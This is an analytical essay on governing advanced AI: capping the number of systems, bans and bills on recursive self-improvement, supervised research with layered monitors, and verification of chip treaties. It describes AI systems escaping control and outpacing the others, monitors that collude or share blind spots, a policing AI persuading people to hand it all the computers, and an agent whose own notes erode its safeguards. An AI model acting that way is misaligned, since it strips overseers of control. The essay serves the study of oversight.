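The Nanny would also have to gain power over every country. Goertzel thinks either one group would install it without asking the rest of the world, or the most powerful governments would have to cooperate more closely than they do now. Turchin and colleagues think governments are unlikely to create a Nanny together unless a spectacular accident frightens them into it. They also warn that building an AI to stop all other countries' AI projects could look like an act of war, so rivals might attack before it was finished. Fearon's model of preventive war fits this case well.

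### Weaker guards and cheaper AI

Turchin and colleagues describe three weaker versions of the Nanny that would not need to be superintelligent. The simplest is a surveillance system with little intelligence that enforces a ban on self-improving AI. A more capable version would rely on a vast store of knowledge, and another would be a network of specialised systems acting as AI police. These versions would be easier to make safe, but they might fail to recognise a more intelligent system. Goertzel expected his Nanny to spot dangerous projects as easily as a person could spot trouble in a room of chimpanzees, and a weaker version would lack that advantage in intelligence.

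Turchin and colleagues also sort possible futures by the number of superintelligent systems. Two might reach a tense balance like that of the Cold War. Several to dozens could resemble today's countries, while thousands to billions could resemble a human population, with no system far above human level. They expect more systems to survive if self-improvement is slow, because a system that improved quickly could leave the rest behind. If so, a law that fixed the number at five would also have to control how fast each system improved, or only one might soon remain.

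Another of their ideas is to reduce the demand for dangerous AI. A developer would design a safe "robotic brain" that could do almost any job but could not improve itself, and sell it very cheaply to everyone. If a company could license this system for $20 million a year, it would have little reason to spend $2 billion developing its own. Developers of riskier systems would also lose customers, and with them much of their research money.

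This would work less well on buyers who want an advantage over their rivals. An army gains no lead from a product that its enemies can also buy, so it would still have a reason to build something better. That reason would grow as the frozen product fell further behind what developers could make. Buyers could also use the product to help design its replacement. Turchin and colleagues describe a similar danger in systems that combine people and AI, which might produce a more powerful AI that no longer needed the people. They conclude that any such arrangement would also need AI police.

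### A group that polices its members

*Trustworthy Computing*, a 2018 forum post, describes how a group of AI systems could agree to improve slowly and enforce the agreement on one another. Each system could keep changing as long as an inspector could still understand it.

A simple program called the Gateway would decide which systems could run on the group's computers, following rules set by the members and by people. Each member would have a Monitor, a program that could read that member's code and inner workings. A Watcher would search for AI systems running on other computers. If a member broke the rules or an outsider appeared, the Gateway would give extra computing power to a Sheriff, which would investigate, propose a response and carry it out once the members agreed.

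To admit a new member, existing members would first inspect the code of its Monitor and approve it with digital signatures. The candidate would then write a version of itself that met the group's rules. The Gateway would run this version only after the Monitor had checked it. After a set number of days, a more capable Monitor would take over, so that the member could not become too advanced for its Monitor to check.

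The scheme requires members of similar ability. In the post's group of 20, if all had equal computing power and 19 lent the Sheriff 90% of theirs, the Sheriff would have about 17 times as much as a lone defector. That might be enough against a slightly better system, but in the post's example, a defector discovers how to use its computers a thousand times more efficiently. The group could then be sure of stopping the defector only by cutting off computers it needed to survive.

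Otherwise, the Sheriff would have to improve itself faster than the defector. The post admits that the Sheriff could become too complex for any member or Monitor to check, and that it might persuade people to give it all the computers and destroy the other members. The post argues that a Sheriff would still be easier to make safe than an AI that ruled permanently, because its goals would have less time to drift during a short task. This is reasonable if drift is slow, but the customer-service agent that Shao and colleagues tested went wrong within ten conversations. The group would also relax its limits on self-improvement in an emergency, when a mistake would be hardest to correct.

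### Joint international projects

Governments could instead put the most advanced research under joint human control. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes one highly secure facility that would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would ban large training runs everywhere else and share the benefits of the research. Specialised systems, such as those that read medical scans, could continue as before.

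MAGIC would first try to match the abilities of existing models with designs it could prove safe. It would then expand those abilities slowly, and stop if it could not prove the next system safe. As a monopoly, MAGIC could wait for these proofs while the ban held.

Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a limit of 10²⁴ arithmetic operations per training run and expected to lower it as developers learned to do more with less computing. Grok-3 used more than a hundred times that amount in 2025. A treaty with the original limit would therefore need rules for the many models that already exceed it.

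They concede that a single centre might find safe designs more slowly than a variety of research groups would, and suggest that MAGIC could be a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories. Such a network would be close to a small fixed set, but it would have more sites to guard than a single centre. They do not consider whether governments would agree to the plan.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) gives a more detailed design. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, modelled the project on Intelsat, an intergovernmental body set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. The nine founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban frontier training outside the project and hire one or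 more companies to do it inside. Other countries that stopped frontier training would receive shares, cheap access to the AI and a promise that the project would not use AI to violate their sovereignty.

The United States would have 52% of the votes, so it could make most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI or when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six founders. The other eight founders would hold 15%, giving all nine 67%, just enough for a major decision. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, and the remaining 23% would be for sale, including to companies, which could not vote. If companies bought the whole 23% and only countries' shares counted, the American share of the vote would rise to 67.5%, and the only remaining check on its major decisions would be the need for five other founders to agree.

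The design therefore adds physical checks. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of all the founding countries would have access to switches that could shut the centres down. If the technology allowed, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model, and nobody could run the model unless six founders agreed.

Choosing how many founders must agree to shut the project down is difficult. If any one founder could do it, a trade dispute might stop the project. If a majority had to agree, five governments could keep the project running even if the other four thought it dangerous. Requiring any three to agree would be a compromise.

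This project would keep developing AI and eventually build superintelligence. It would fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. Forethought expects this to bring advanced AI sooner, but considers that worth accepting if the project gets far enough ahead to pause at dangerous moments.

| Design | Advanced AI allowed | May it improve? | How it prevents others |
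|---|---|---|---|
| AI Nanny | One system | Only slowly, with fixed goals | Surveillance and robots |
| Robotic brains | Many copies of a safe design | No | Cheap sales reduce demand |
| *Trustworthy Computing* | A group, such as 20 systems | Yes, if Monitors can follow the changes | Control of computers, and a Sheriff |
| MAGIC | One facility, or fewer than ten laboratories | Yes, after proof of safety | A ban on large training runs |
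| Forethought's 2026 project | One project | Yes, up to superintelligence | A ban among members, and benefits for others |

### Five frozen systems that do not compete

A plan that sounds simpler would allow five named AI systems, bar any changes to them, forbid them to compete and prevent anyone from building a sixth. Suppose five governments each own one system, and the systems are equally capable and obey their owners.

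Even if the systems did not compete on their own, their owners would use them to compete. Each government could ask its system to design weapons, win export markets or find weaknesses in the other four. A freeze would not prevent this, because the systems could do all of it without changing themselves. Owners would then compete mainly on computing power instead of better designs. An owner that ran its system on three times as many chips could get about three times as much work from it.

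The plan would therefore need to limit each owner's computing and what each owner could ask its system to do. Joint ownership would weaken the motive to compete, since all five governments would share the gains, but it might not remove that motive. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that teams can race one another even within a single project.

Someone would also have to decide who could add a sixth system. The procedure in *Trustworthy Computing* requires every member's approval. If each of the five owners had an independent 80% chance of accepting an applicant, the applicant would get in 33% of the time if the vote had to be unanimous and 94% of the time if it needed only a majority. Requiring unanimity would keep out dangerous applicants more often, but it would also let one owner exclude a rival for selfish reasons.

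A rejected applicant might build its system anyway. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2014) stresses that making some advanced systems safe is not enough, because a plan must also stop most of the others from doing serious harm. The owners would have to detect secret projects and be willing to use force against them, or offer outsiders enough that they have no reason to build their own system. Forethought's 2026 project tries the second approach by giving shares and access to countries that stay out of the race.

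Errors would be harder to repair in a frozen system. Its goals might have drifted, or they might have been wrong from the start. To deal with drift, Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) suggests restoring systems to an earlier, well-tested state, or putting important decisions to a vote among several systems. Suppose each of the five has an independent 5% chance of drifting in a year, and their owners reset them all every January. The chance that a majority drift in the same year is about 0.12%. Over the 200 years that Goertzel proposed for his Nanny, the chance of this happening at least once is about 21%, whereas a single system would almost certainly drift at least once.

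These methods would not correct a goal that was wrong from the start. A reset would restore the same goal, and a vote would not remove it if all five systems shared it. They could also preserve mistaken values for a very long time. Forethought argues that AI-based institutions could keep the same goals for millions of years, and warns that this could be disastrous if the goals were badly chosen and too rigid.

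A workable freeze would therefore have to allow repairs that humans approve. The owners could change one system, repeat its safety tests and compare it with the other four before changing them. But an owner could present an upgrade as a repair, so outsiders would have to inspect every change. If the inspectors found the same serious flaw in all five, the owners might have to choose between running five unsafe systems and switching off the only systems able to stop a sixth.

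If one of the five simply malfunctions, its owner can switch it off and the others can take over its work, provided they have spare computing. A system that escapes its owner's control and breaks the freeze is much more dangerous, because the other four still obey the freeze. Suppose all five start with equal capability, the capabilities of the other four can be added together, and the escaped system doubles its own every month. It would match the other four combined after two months and be twice as strong after three.

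People would have to cut off the rogue system's computers within that time or let the other four systems improve themselves too. Letting them improve would bring back the problem of the Sheriff. People would also be assuming that the other four were still trustworthy, although they might share the rogue's flaw or side with it.

The five-system plan would therefore need a body that could ration computing, admit members, approve repairs and use force in an emergency. That body would hold far more power than any of today's AI developers, and people would have to trust it as well as the five systems.

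### Concentration of power

The main objection to all these plans is that whoever controls the permitted systems could end up controlling everyone else. Forethought examined this danger in its 2024 note on whether the United States and its allies should merge their AGI projects into one. A single project would have more resources than any of the projects it replaced. Fewer outside experts would have the skill and motive to expose its misconduct. It would also have less reason to sell its best AI, so the rest of the world would fall further behind.

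A single project would probably work closely with the US government, which would leave fewer independent centres of power. This could make a coup easier. For example, an official might arrange for the AI to be secretly loyal to him, and without competing developers, fewer people could discover the secret loyalty.

Forethought also doubted that merging would reduce racing much. A merger would end most competition between Western companies, but China might respond by speeding up its own work or trying harder to steal the model. Companies would also lose the incentive to look safer than their rivals. Forethought's best guess was that a merger would do more harm than good, but it was very uncertain.

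Supporters of a single project can reply that good rules would limit its power. The rules could require it to let many companies adapt and sell its models and to publish its risk assessments, and could ban it from political lobbying and investing in the media. The 2024 note argues that such rules would help, but less than competition would. A company with rivals loses customers if it withholds its best products, while a monopoly can drop a rule once it is strong enough to ignore whoever made it.

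Forethought's 2026 design answers part of this objection by dividing control among countries. Each founding country would have a selfish reason to insist on checks, because it would fear domination by the others. The switches and the divided model would also be harder to ignore than a written promise. But these safeguards would work only if governments used them in time and nobody secretly made a complete copy of the model.

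Another reply is that competition might not keep power divided either. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that in a fast intelligence explosion, the first project to build AGI could determine what happened next and would share power only if it chose to. Having ten competing developers would then offer little protection once one of them won. *AI centralization and the One Ring*, which deliberately presents only the case against a single project, concedes that decentralised development may make it harder to maintain high safety standards.

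The choice depends partly on how likely AI systems are to take over by themselves. Suppose merging all projects would cut that risk by a fifth but add 4 percentage points to the risk of a permanent dictatorship, and that the two outcomes would be equally bad. Merging would then increase the overall danger if the risk of an AI takeover is 10%, because it would remove only 2 points of that risk, but reduce the danger if the risk is 50%, because it would remove 10. Forethought put the risk from misalignment below 10% in 2024 and acknowledged that its conclusion might change if AI takeover or the spread of dangerous weapons mattered more than it thought.

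The 2024 note also describes a compromise. A central project would carry out only the first stage of training and the safety tests. It would then share models nearly as good as its best one with several private companies, which would adapt them and compete for customers. This would end the race to train larger models while leaving many organisations with powerful AI. But the project would keep its best model to itself, so outsiders would need a way to check how the project was using it.

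## Proposed bans and limits on self-improvement

A law could limit self-improvement without settling who should own advanced AI. Since 2024, scientists, campaigners, national leaders and legislators have proposed such limits, in texts ranging from a statement of principle to a state bill on how companies may use their computers. None of these proposals is law yet, and they vary widely in what they would forbid.

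### Statements and a federal bill

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings about extreme risks from AI. They agreed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. The rule also covers creating new systems of similar or greater ability, so a system could not avoid the rule by building a successor.

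The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must not cross. It left the choice of limits to governments. One example on its website resembled the Beijing rule, but covered only systems able to copy or "significantly" improve themselves without authorisation.

A year later, 22 organisations signed AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026*, dated 24 September 2026. They want governments to limit recursive self-improvement (RSI) until it can be done safely. At present, each company sets its own limit and judges for itself whether it has reached that limit. The signatories want governments to turn these limits into one common threshold, with independent checks and an authority able to enforce the rules. The rules would also cover models that a company uses only internally.

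National leaders had been more cautious three days earlier, when the President of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its 22 signatories at launch came from 20 countries and the European Commission, and included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore and South Africa, but nobody from the United States or China. They wrote that AI must remain under human control, and called for independent testing, common standards and shared reports of serious incidents. They also suggested exploring an international institution that could convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. None of these requests limits self-improvement. The leaders did not name any thresholds, but a future one could cover it.

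Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, welcomed the leaders' call but wanted them to go further. *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement* (Brakel, 2026) urged countries to press companies to limit their use of RSI immediately, until research had made it safe. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, had made the same request.

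Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, has proposed a ban in his Human Control Over AI Act. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, describes the plan from a summary Khanna gave CNBC in September, before he introduced the bill. It would ban models that recursively improve themselves, or that "on their own" alter their core goals or their containment and shutdown controls. Developers could go ahead with such models only once federal safeguards were in place and an agency had given its approval. A new agency would license the training and deployment of models, and its auditors would work inside every frontier laboratory. The bill will have to be reintroduced if it has not passed by 3 January 2027, when a new Congress begins.

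| Text | What it limits | Whom it covers | What lifts the limit | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing statement | Copying or improving itself, or building an equal or stronger system | Any AI system | Human approval and assistance | None |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines | Left to governments | Left to governments | Left to governments | Left to governments |
| AI Safety Connect | RSI beyond a common threshold | Frontier developers | Evidence that RSI is safe | Left to a new authority |
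| Heads-of-state call | Nothing specific to self-improvement | Companies and governments | Does not apply | None |
| Human Control Over AI Act | RSI, and changes to a model's own objectives or controls | Mainly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI | Federal safeguards and agency approval | Criminal penalties for staff who disable safeguards or knowingly deploy an unauthorised system |

The criminal penalties may leave a gap if "deploy" doesn't include internal use, because a laboratory could run recursive self-improvement on its own computers for months before releasing anything.

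### Other targets for a law

The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* announces a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. After the pause, the permanent ban would apply to superintelligence, however a developer reached it, rather than to self-improvement itself. But regulators would have to recognise when a system was about to become superintelligent.

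The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, proposed by George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, would track how well frontier systems can do AI research on their own (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*). Monitoring would not prevent self-improvement by itself, but a regulator would need the same information to enforce a ban.

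California legislators introduced a package of bills on 7 December 2026 that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). The San Francisco Focal's *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) names State Senator Jerry McNerney as the moratorium's sponsor.

Two other bills in the package, described in Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), would regulate AI research without banning RSI. Under AB 1, developers would have to assess and address severe threats, including RSI, before they used a model internally or released it. The state's emergency office could order a company to suspend a model's training, use or release. Under SB 27, developers would publish monthly reports on how they divided their computing power among research,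 serving customers and reducing risk. The emergency office could then limit the computing power used for frontier research, require a minimum share for reducing risk, and delay the use of new models to automate AI research.

SB 27 has a practical advantage over a ban, because an inspector can measure computing without deciding whether a particular experiment counts as RSI. But its limits could be set as a share of each company's computing, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, reports that the AI commentator known as Roon worries about such caps. If the cap on research were 40%, a company with 100,000 chips could use 40,000 of them for research. If it bought another 100,000 to serve customers, it could use 80,000, doubling its research computing without breaking the cap. Mowshowitz notes that the bill could also lead to absolute limits on how far capabilities advance. He endorses the bill, although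 he would have thought it too risky a year earlier.

AB 1 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Wang and colleagues saw safeguards weaken in models with 8 billion parameters. A model of that size trained on 36 trillion tokens would need about 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations, using the common estimate of six operations per parameter per training token, which is well below the threshold. Such models are much less dangerous than the largest ones, so the exemption is reasonable today, but it would become less so if developers learned to build powerful systems with less computing.

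White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that California's session starts in earnest on 4 January 2027. Congress could still override the state. Newsweek reports that a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, would block state laws on AI model development for three years, though nobody has formally introduced it.

### Three cases

To see what these texts would change, suppose a regulator has to judge three systems:

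- a customer-service agent that edits its own memory
- an AI that writes 90% of its successor's code while people review the work
- an AI that designs, tests and launches each successor with nobody involved

| Text | Agent edits its memory | AI writes 90% of the code under review | AI runs the whole loop alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing statement | Unclear | Probably allowed | Forbidden |
| Global Call's example | Allowed unless the improvement is "significant" | Probably allowed | Forbidden |
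| AI Safety Connect | Probably allowed | Depends on the threshold | Limited until safe |
| Heads-of-state call | Allowed | Allowed | Against its principle of human control, but not banned |
| Human Control Over AI Act | Unclear | Unclear | Banned until an agency approves |
| SB 27 | Allowed | Allowed, within any limits the state sets | Allowed, within any limits the state sets |

An agent's memory complicates these limits because a note can change what the agent does without changing its weights. The agent that Shao and colleagues tested learned from one good rating to give refunds freely. Under Khanna's bill, a regulator would have to decide whether this changed a "core objective". The agent's instructions had not changed, but it no longer protected the company's money. The ban on RSI might also cover this agent, since the loosest definitions of RSI include agents that keep refining their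 own notes.

The Beijing rule has a similar problem with approval. The agent's owner presumably switched its memory on, but may never have seen the note about refunds. If switching on the memory counts as explicit approval, the rule does little to control what the agent learns, but requiring approval for each note would make the agent much less useful.

Whether Khanna's bill would ban an AI that writes most of its successor depends on the scope of the phrase "on their own". In Stan's description, the phrase clearly applies to models that change their objectives or controls, but it may not apply to recursive self-improvement. If it doesn't, human review is no defence, and the bill could ban much of what Anthropic already does. If it does, a court would have to decide how much review is enough to avoid the ban.

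A percentage cap on AI's share of the work would also be unclear, because the share depends on what is measured. Claude writes more than 90% of Anthropic's new code but, by the company's estimate, led 26% of its research in August. Under a 50% cap, Anthropic would break the law if the share were measured by code and comply if it were measured by research.

The scientists wrote in the Beijing statement that no system should be *able* to improve itself without approval, which is stricter than a ban on unapproved self-improvement. An AI that writes 90% of its successor's code under review might be able to continue without the reviewers. On this reading, the developer would need controls that the AI could not get around, as well as the reviewers' approval.

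Even the AI that runs the whole loop can be hard to classify. If a manager approves a month of automated research in advance and supplies the chips, the AI has had both human approval and human assistance, even though it may then make thousands of changes that nobody sees. A useful rule would have to specify how often people must give approval and what they must check each time.

### Models that refuse to help

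Some people concerned about AI safety would have models refuse capabilities research, meaning work that makes AI more powerful, just as developers already train models to refuse help with biological weapons. A model with this rule could keep ordinary notes, but it would refuse to write its successor's code even under close human review. In that respect the rule is stricter than any of the texts in the table.

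One argument for expecting models to accept such a rule is that a model doing this research is building its replacement rather than improving itself, and its developer will discard the old model afterward. Salib uses similar reasoning to predict that capable systems would fear their successors.

But a system as good at research as the best people might find ways to improve itself without changing its values much. For example, it could choose better material to learn from, or reuse its own training method, which has already produced one system with its values. It would then have less reason of its own to refuse to improve itself, so its training would have to instill the rule against doing so.

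The rule would also be hard to apply. If an engineer asks a model to make a program run faster, the request may not show whether the program trains AI or predicts the weather. Refusing broadly would block a lot of harmless programming, but an engineer could get around a narrower rule by splitting a forbidden project into pieces that look harmless. Safety research often needs the same skills, including training new models.

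Refusals can also weaken, as they did when Shao and colleagues' coding agent began using notes from its own past work. And a developer that wanted to race could train the refusal out. The rule might still be a useful second barrier if the law required every developer to include it, because an escaped system would then be less likely to start improving itself.

### Objections to a ban

A ban would delay the benefits of better AI, such as new medicines, along with the dangers. By METR's tentative estimates, Anthropic would need about 20 months without AI's help to make the progress it now makes in a year. Such a delay would harm people waiting for a treatment, although existing models could still work on medicine during the ban.

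Supporters can answer that the delay is the purpose of the ban, because safety research and governments need time to catch up. This works only if safety research slows less than AI development does. AI also helps with safety research, so a ban on all AI-led research could slow both. SB 27 partly avoids this problem by letting the state reserve a share of computing for reducing risk.

Vague definitions could make a ban either too broad or too easy to evade. Sherman's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, a proposed change to a House of Representatives bill, would extend a legal definition to any AI process that "may possess" certain properties. The list of properties includes "recursively self-improving AI", alongside misalignment and hacking, under the heading "ambition". Almost any capable model may possess such a property, so a company could not tell from this clause whether the definition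 covered its product.

Legislators can make a ban less vague by listing activities instead of naming recursive self-improvement. For example, they could forbid an AI from starting a training run above a certain size, altering the tests its successor must pass, or changing its own shutdown controls, unless a named person has approved each action. Developers would look for activities missing from the list, so a regulator would need the power to add new ones quickly. Such a rule probably wouldn't cover the agent's notes about refunds, so the agent's owner would have to deal with them.

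Human approval can also become a formality. Suppose an AI proposes 20 important changes a day and a person needs two hours to check each one. Five people working eight hours a day can keep up. If the AI becomes ten times faster, the company needs 50 reviewers, or the original five can spend only 12 minutes on each change. A company racing its competitors will be tempted to choose the shorter reviews. Conitzer's doubt is more serious, because extra time won't help once reviewers can no longer follow the work.

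A law could require the AI to wait until the reviewers had finished. This would slow the research to a pace that people could follow, as supporters of a ban want, but companies would lose much of the speed that makes automated research valuable to them.

### Supervised self-improvement

In *How to govern self-improving AI*, Ginns, Preston and Murray (2026) doubt that a moratorium is achievable, because every leading developer in every major jurisdiction would have to agree to it and accept verification. They propose letting AI systems do AI research under layers of supervision.

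The research AI would work in a sandbox, a closed computing environment. It could act on the outside world only through a gateway, an ordinary program that would record each action and could block it. Before each project, human researchers would sort the expected actions by risk. Routine work could run at full speed. The AI would need written permission for anything harder to reverse, such as changing how the next model is trained or tested.

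A second AI from the same company would check every action the research AI took. Ginns and colleagues acknowledge that this monitor might share the research AI's blind spots or collude with it. A monitor from another company would therefore have to approve any non-routine action, and it would report to an outside panel. Any monitor could freeze the work immediately, but only a person on the outside panel could restart it. People would also have to approve every successor before it was created.

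Of the three cases, the agent's memory would probably count as routine, and the AI that writes 90% of its successor's code could continue with human permission. An AI could not run the whole loop alone, because a person would have to approve each new generation.

Ginns and colleagues tested the structure on paper against five imagined incidents, each based on something AI systems had done in experiments. It would have stopped three before they took effect. That is encouraging for a first design, but its designers also chose the incidents, and a real system might try something they had not thought of.

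A monitor from another company would help less than a fully independent one, because even models from different families tend to accept the same false claims, as Gorbett and colleagues found. Companies would also be reluctant to show their most valuable research to a rival's model, and Ginns and colleagues recognise that the law might have to compel them to do so.

False alarms could also cause long delays. Suppose the AI takes a million actions a day and the monitors wrongly freeze one in 100,000. The work would stop ten times a day, each time until somebody on the panel had looked at the case. If each restart took an hour, the AI would be idle for about ten hours a day. The company would press for less sensitive monitors, and a rival with no monitors would be working around the clock. A developer that is alone in accepting supervision will therefore fall behind, which is a milder form of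 the problem that Ginns and colleagues see in a moratorium.

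## Whether such limits could be enforced

Rivals in several countries would have to accept the same limit so that no developer fell behind, and each would want proof that the others were complying. Inspectors would have to track chips and large data centres to enforce a cap on the number of frontier AI systems. They would also have to monitor research, code and the everyday use of existing models if the limit were meant to stop AI systems from improving themselves.

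### Why chips are easier to police than research

Frontier AI needs a lot of hardware, which is hard to hide. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' scientific advisers, notes that the computing used for frontier training has doubled about every six months for a decade. Much of it happens in large clusters of machines, which inspectors can monitor more easily than data or algorithms.

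Few companies can make the hardware. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, note that one company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and another, TSMC, makes about 90% of the chips themselves. They think intelligence services could probably find a data centre equivalent to as few as 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, but might miss one equivalent to 1,000 and would struggle to find one equivalent to fewer than 100.

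Research is much harder to detect. A better training method may fit on a few pages, and an existing model uses the same chips whether it is writing software for a bank or designing its own successor. An inspector who counts chips or measures electricity can't tell these two uses apart without reading the work, much of which is confidential.

Scher and colleagues accept that it is much easier to verify that nobody is training a new AI than that an existing one is not doing dangerous research. In August 2025 they could largely set the harder problem aside, because it was not obvious that the models of the time could contribute much to such research. A year later, Claude was leading some of Anthropic's research. A treaty signed now would also have to cover the use of existing models, which Scher and colleagues say would take more invasive measures.

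Controlling chips would still slow self-improvement, because both human and AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. The Oxford study *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) makes the general point that strict control of even one part of the AI supply chain can be useful. But chip controls would not determine the number of AI systems, since the same chips can run a few models or many.

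### MIRI's draft treaty

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, have drafted a treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. The United States and China would lead the coalition and at first be the only members of its Executive Council. A technical body would track chips, approve training runs and coordinate inspections.

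| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training run below 10²² operations | Allowed without approval |
| Training run from 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and may use only listed methods |
| Training run above 10²⁴ operations | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine |
| Further training of an older model above 10²³ operations | Banned |
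| Cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s | Allowed only in a declared, monitored facility |

The ban would cover new models well below today's frontier. In the 2026 conference version, Scher and colleagues note that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the limit.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would own that many. These chips, running continuously at a realistic efficiency, would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. A small company could therefore train modest models without permission, but breaking the upper limit would be slow.

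Each country would have 120 days to find its larger clusters and bring them into declared facilities. It would then update its register of chips every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. The Executive Council could also cap production, so that no country could stockpile chips, leave the treaty and race ahead.

These rules would not stop all self-modification. A model with 8 billion parameters that retrained itself on a billion tokens would use about 5 × 10¹⁹ operations, which is 1/200 of the lowest threshold. An agent could also rewrite its notes and tools without any training run.

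The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods, training spread across many sites, alternatives to machine learning, and more efficient chips. The technical body would ban some of this work and monitor the rest. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, and auditors could work inside high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers and their families could claim asylum abroad.

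Scher and colleagues think limits on AI research could be enforced because few people can do frontier research. They estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But AI systems can now do some of the same work, and one developer can run millions of copies. Tracking a few thousand people would therefore no longer cover all the people and AI systems able to do the research.

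The inspection procedure also has a gap. A country that suspects a hidden site can request a challenge inspection, and the host must open the site within 24 hours of the Executive Council's decision. But that decision must be unanimous, so while the United States and China are the only members, either could veto an inspection of its own territory. A veto would look suspicious, and each country would still have its own spies and satellites, but the inspectors would be unable to check whether the suspicion was correct.

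Members could take "Protective Actions" against other members or non-members only if diplomacy and sanctions failed. These actions range from hacking to military strikes on AI hardware.

In 2025, Scher and colleagues believed that the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but that the political will did not exist. In the conference version, they also acknowledge that the treaty would give up some benefits of AI, erase the American lead, risk leaks of sensitive information and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse.

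### AI 2040: Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development instead of halting it. Each country would regulate its own companies and check that the other was doing the same. They would ban sudden bursts of automated AI research, pause in the mid-2030s when systems were about as capable as the best human experts, and reach superintelligence around 2040.

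Unlike MIRI's treaty, Plan A would keep many developers in business and let more of them catch up. It would limit how fast they may advance. In Gan's model, limiting speed made much more difference than reducing the number of labs from three to two.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the scenario, explains how the two countries could cooperate without trusting each other. They would trace existing chips through sales records, move them into licensed data centres, and let each other's auditors monitor the work. Chip factories would sell only to licensed customers.

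An evaluator at METR, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, argues that rules would be far easier to enforce if developers published nearly all their research, including training methods, while keeping their customers' data private. At present, evaluators send companies a list of questions and get back answers that lawyers have reviewed. If the research were public, rival researchers could check whether a company was following a rule. The evaluator concedes that companies would lose extremely valuable secrets and the United States would lose much of its lead.

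Publishing the research would also address a problem that Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, sees in any treaty that allows some progress. An international body would have to judge whether the next system was safe, and the evidence would contain trade secrets. Its staff could leak those secrets to a rival government and speed up that government's hidden project. Under Plan A, few secrets would be left to leak, but people running a hidden project could read the published research too.

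The plan also includes a safeguard in case it collapses. The world's computing power would keep growing during the slowdown, so a renewed race could begin with ten or a hundred times as many chips. The United States and China would therefore each be able to disable or destroy the other's newer data centres. Each country might hold a switch that disables the other's centres, or the centres might be built in third countries, such as American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. An attack there would be less likely to start a world war than an attack on either country's own soil.

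The threat to destroy the data centres could become less credible over time. In the scenario, AI does most paid work by the late 2030s, so carrying out the threat would wreck much of the economy. A government might tolerate a serious violation rather than do that, and its rival would know this.

### Checking Plan A's numbers

The AI Futures Project estimates that about 99% of AI computing sits in large data centres that governments could declare. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the two countries could trace 98.5% of existing chips. Smuggling offers a way to test these figures, because sales records do not show the real owners of smuggled chips.

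Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. The scenario assumes a world total of about 200 million H100s at the start of 2029. The 1 per cent that Plan A leaves unaccounted for would be 2 million, which is more than even Epoch AI's upper estimate.

The 99% estimate looks weaker for China alone. The median estimate of smuggled computing would have been about a third of China's total at the end of 2025. If China had hidden only a tenth of its smuggled chips from a treaty signed then, more than 3% of its computing would have been missing, twice what Astral Codex Ten allows. In Plan A's scenario, a covert project has about 500,000 H100s, fewer than Epoch AI thinks smugglers had already delivered. But many smuggled chips may be in large data centres that satellites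 can see, and older chips will wear out. The 99% figure is plausible for the world as a whole but too optimistic about how little a single determined government could hide.

The AI Futures Project also estimates that verification equipment would add 0.1 to 1% to the cost of a new data centre, or $10 million to $100 million for one that costs $10 billion. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that one type of this equipment, taps on a data centre's outside connections, would have an upfront cost below 0.01% of the data centre's cost, or less than $1 million in this example. Tapping the much heavier traffic inside the building is harder.

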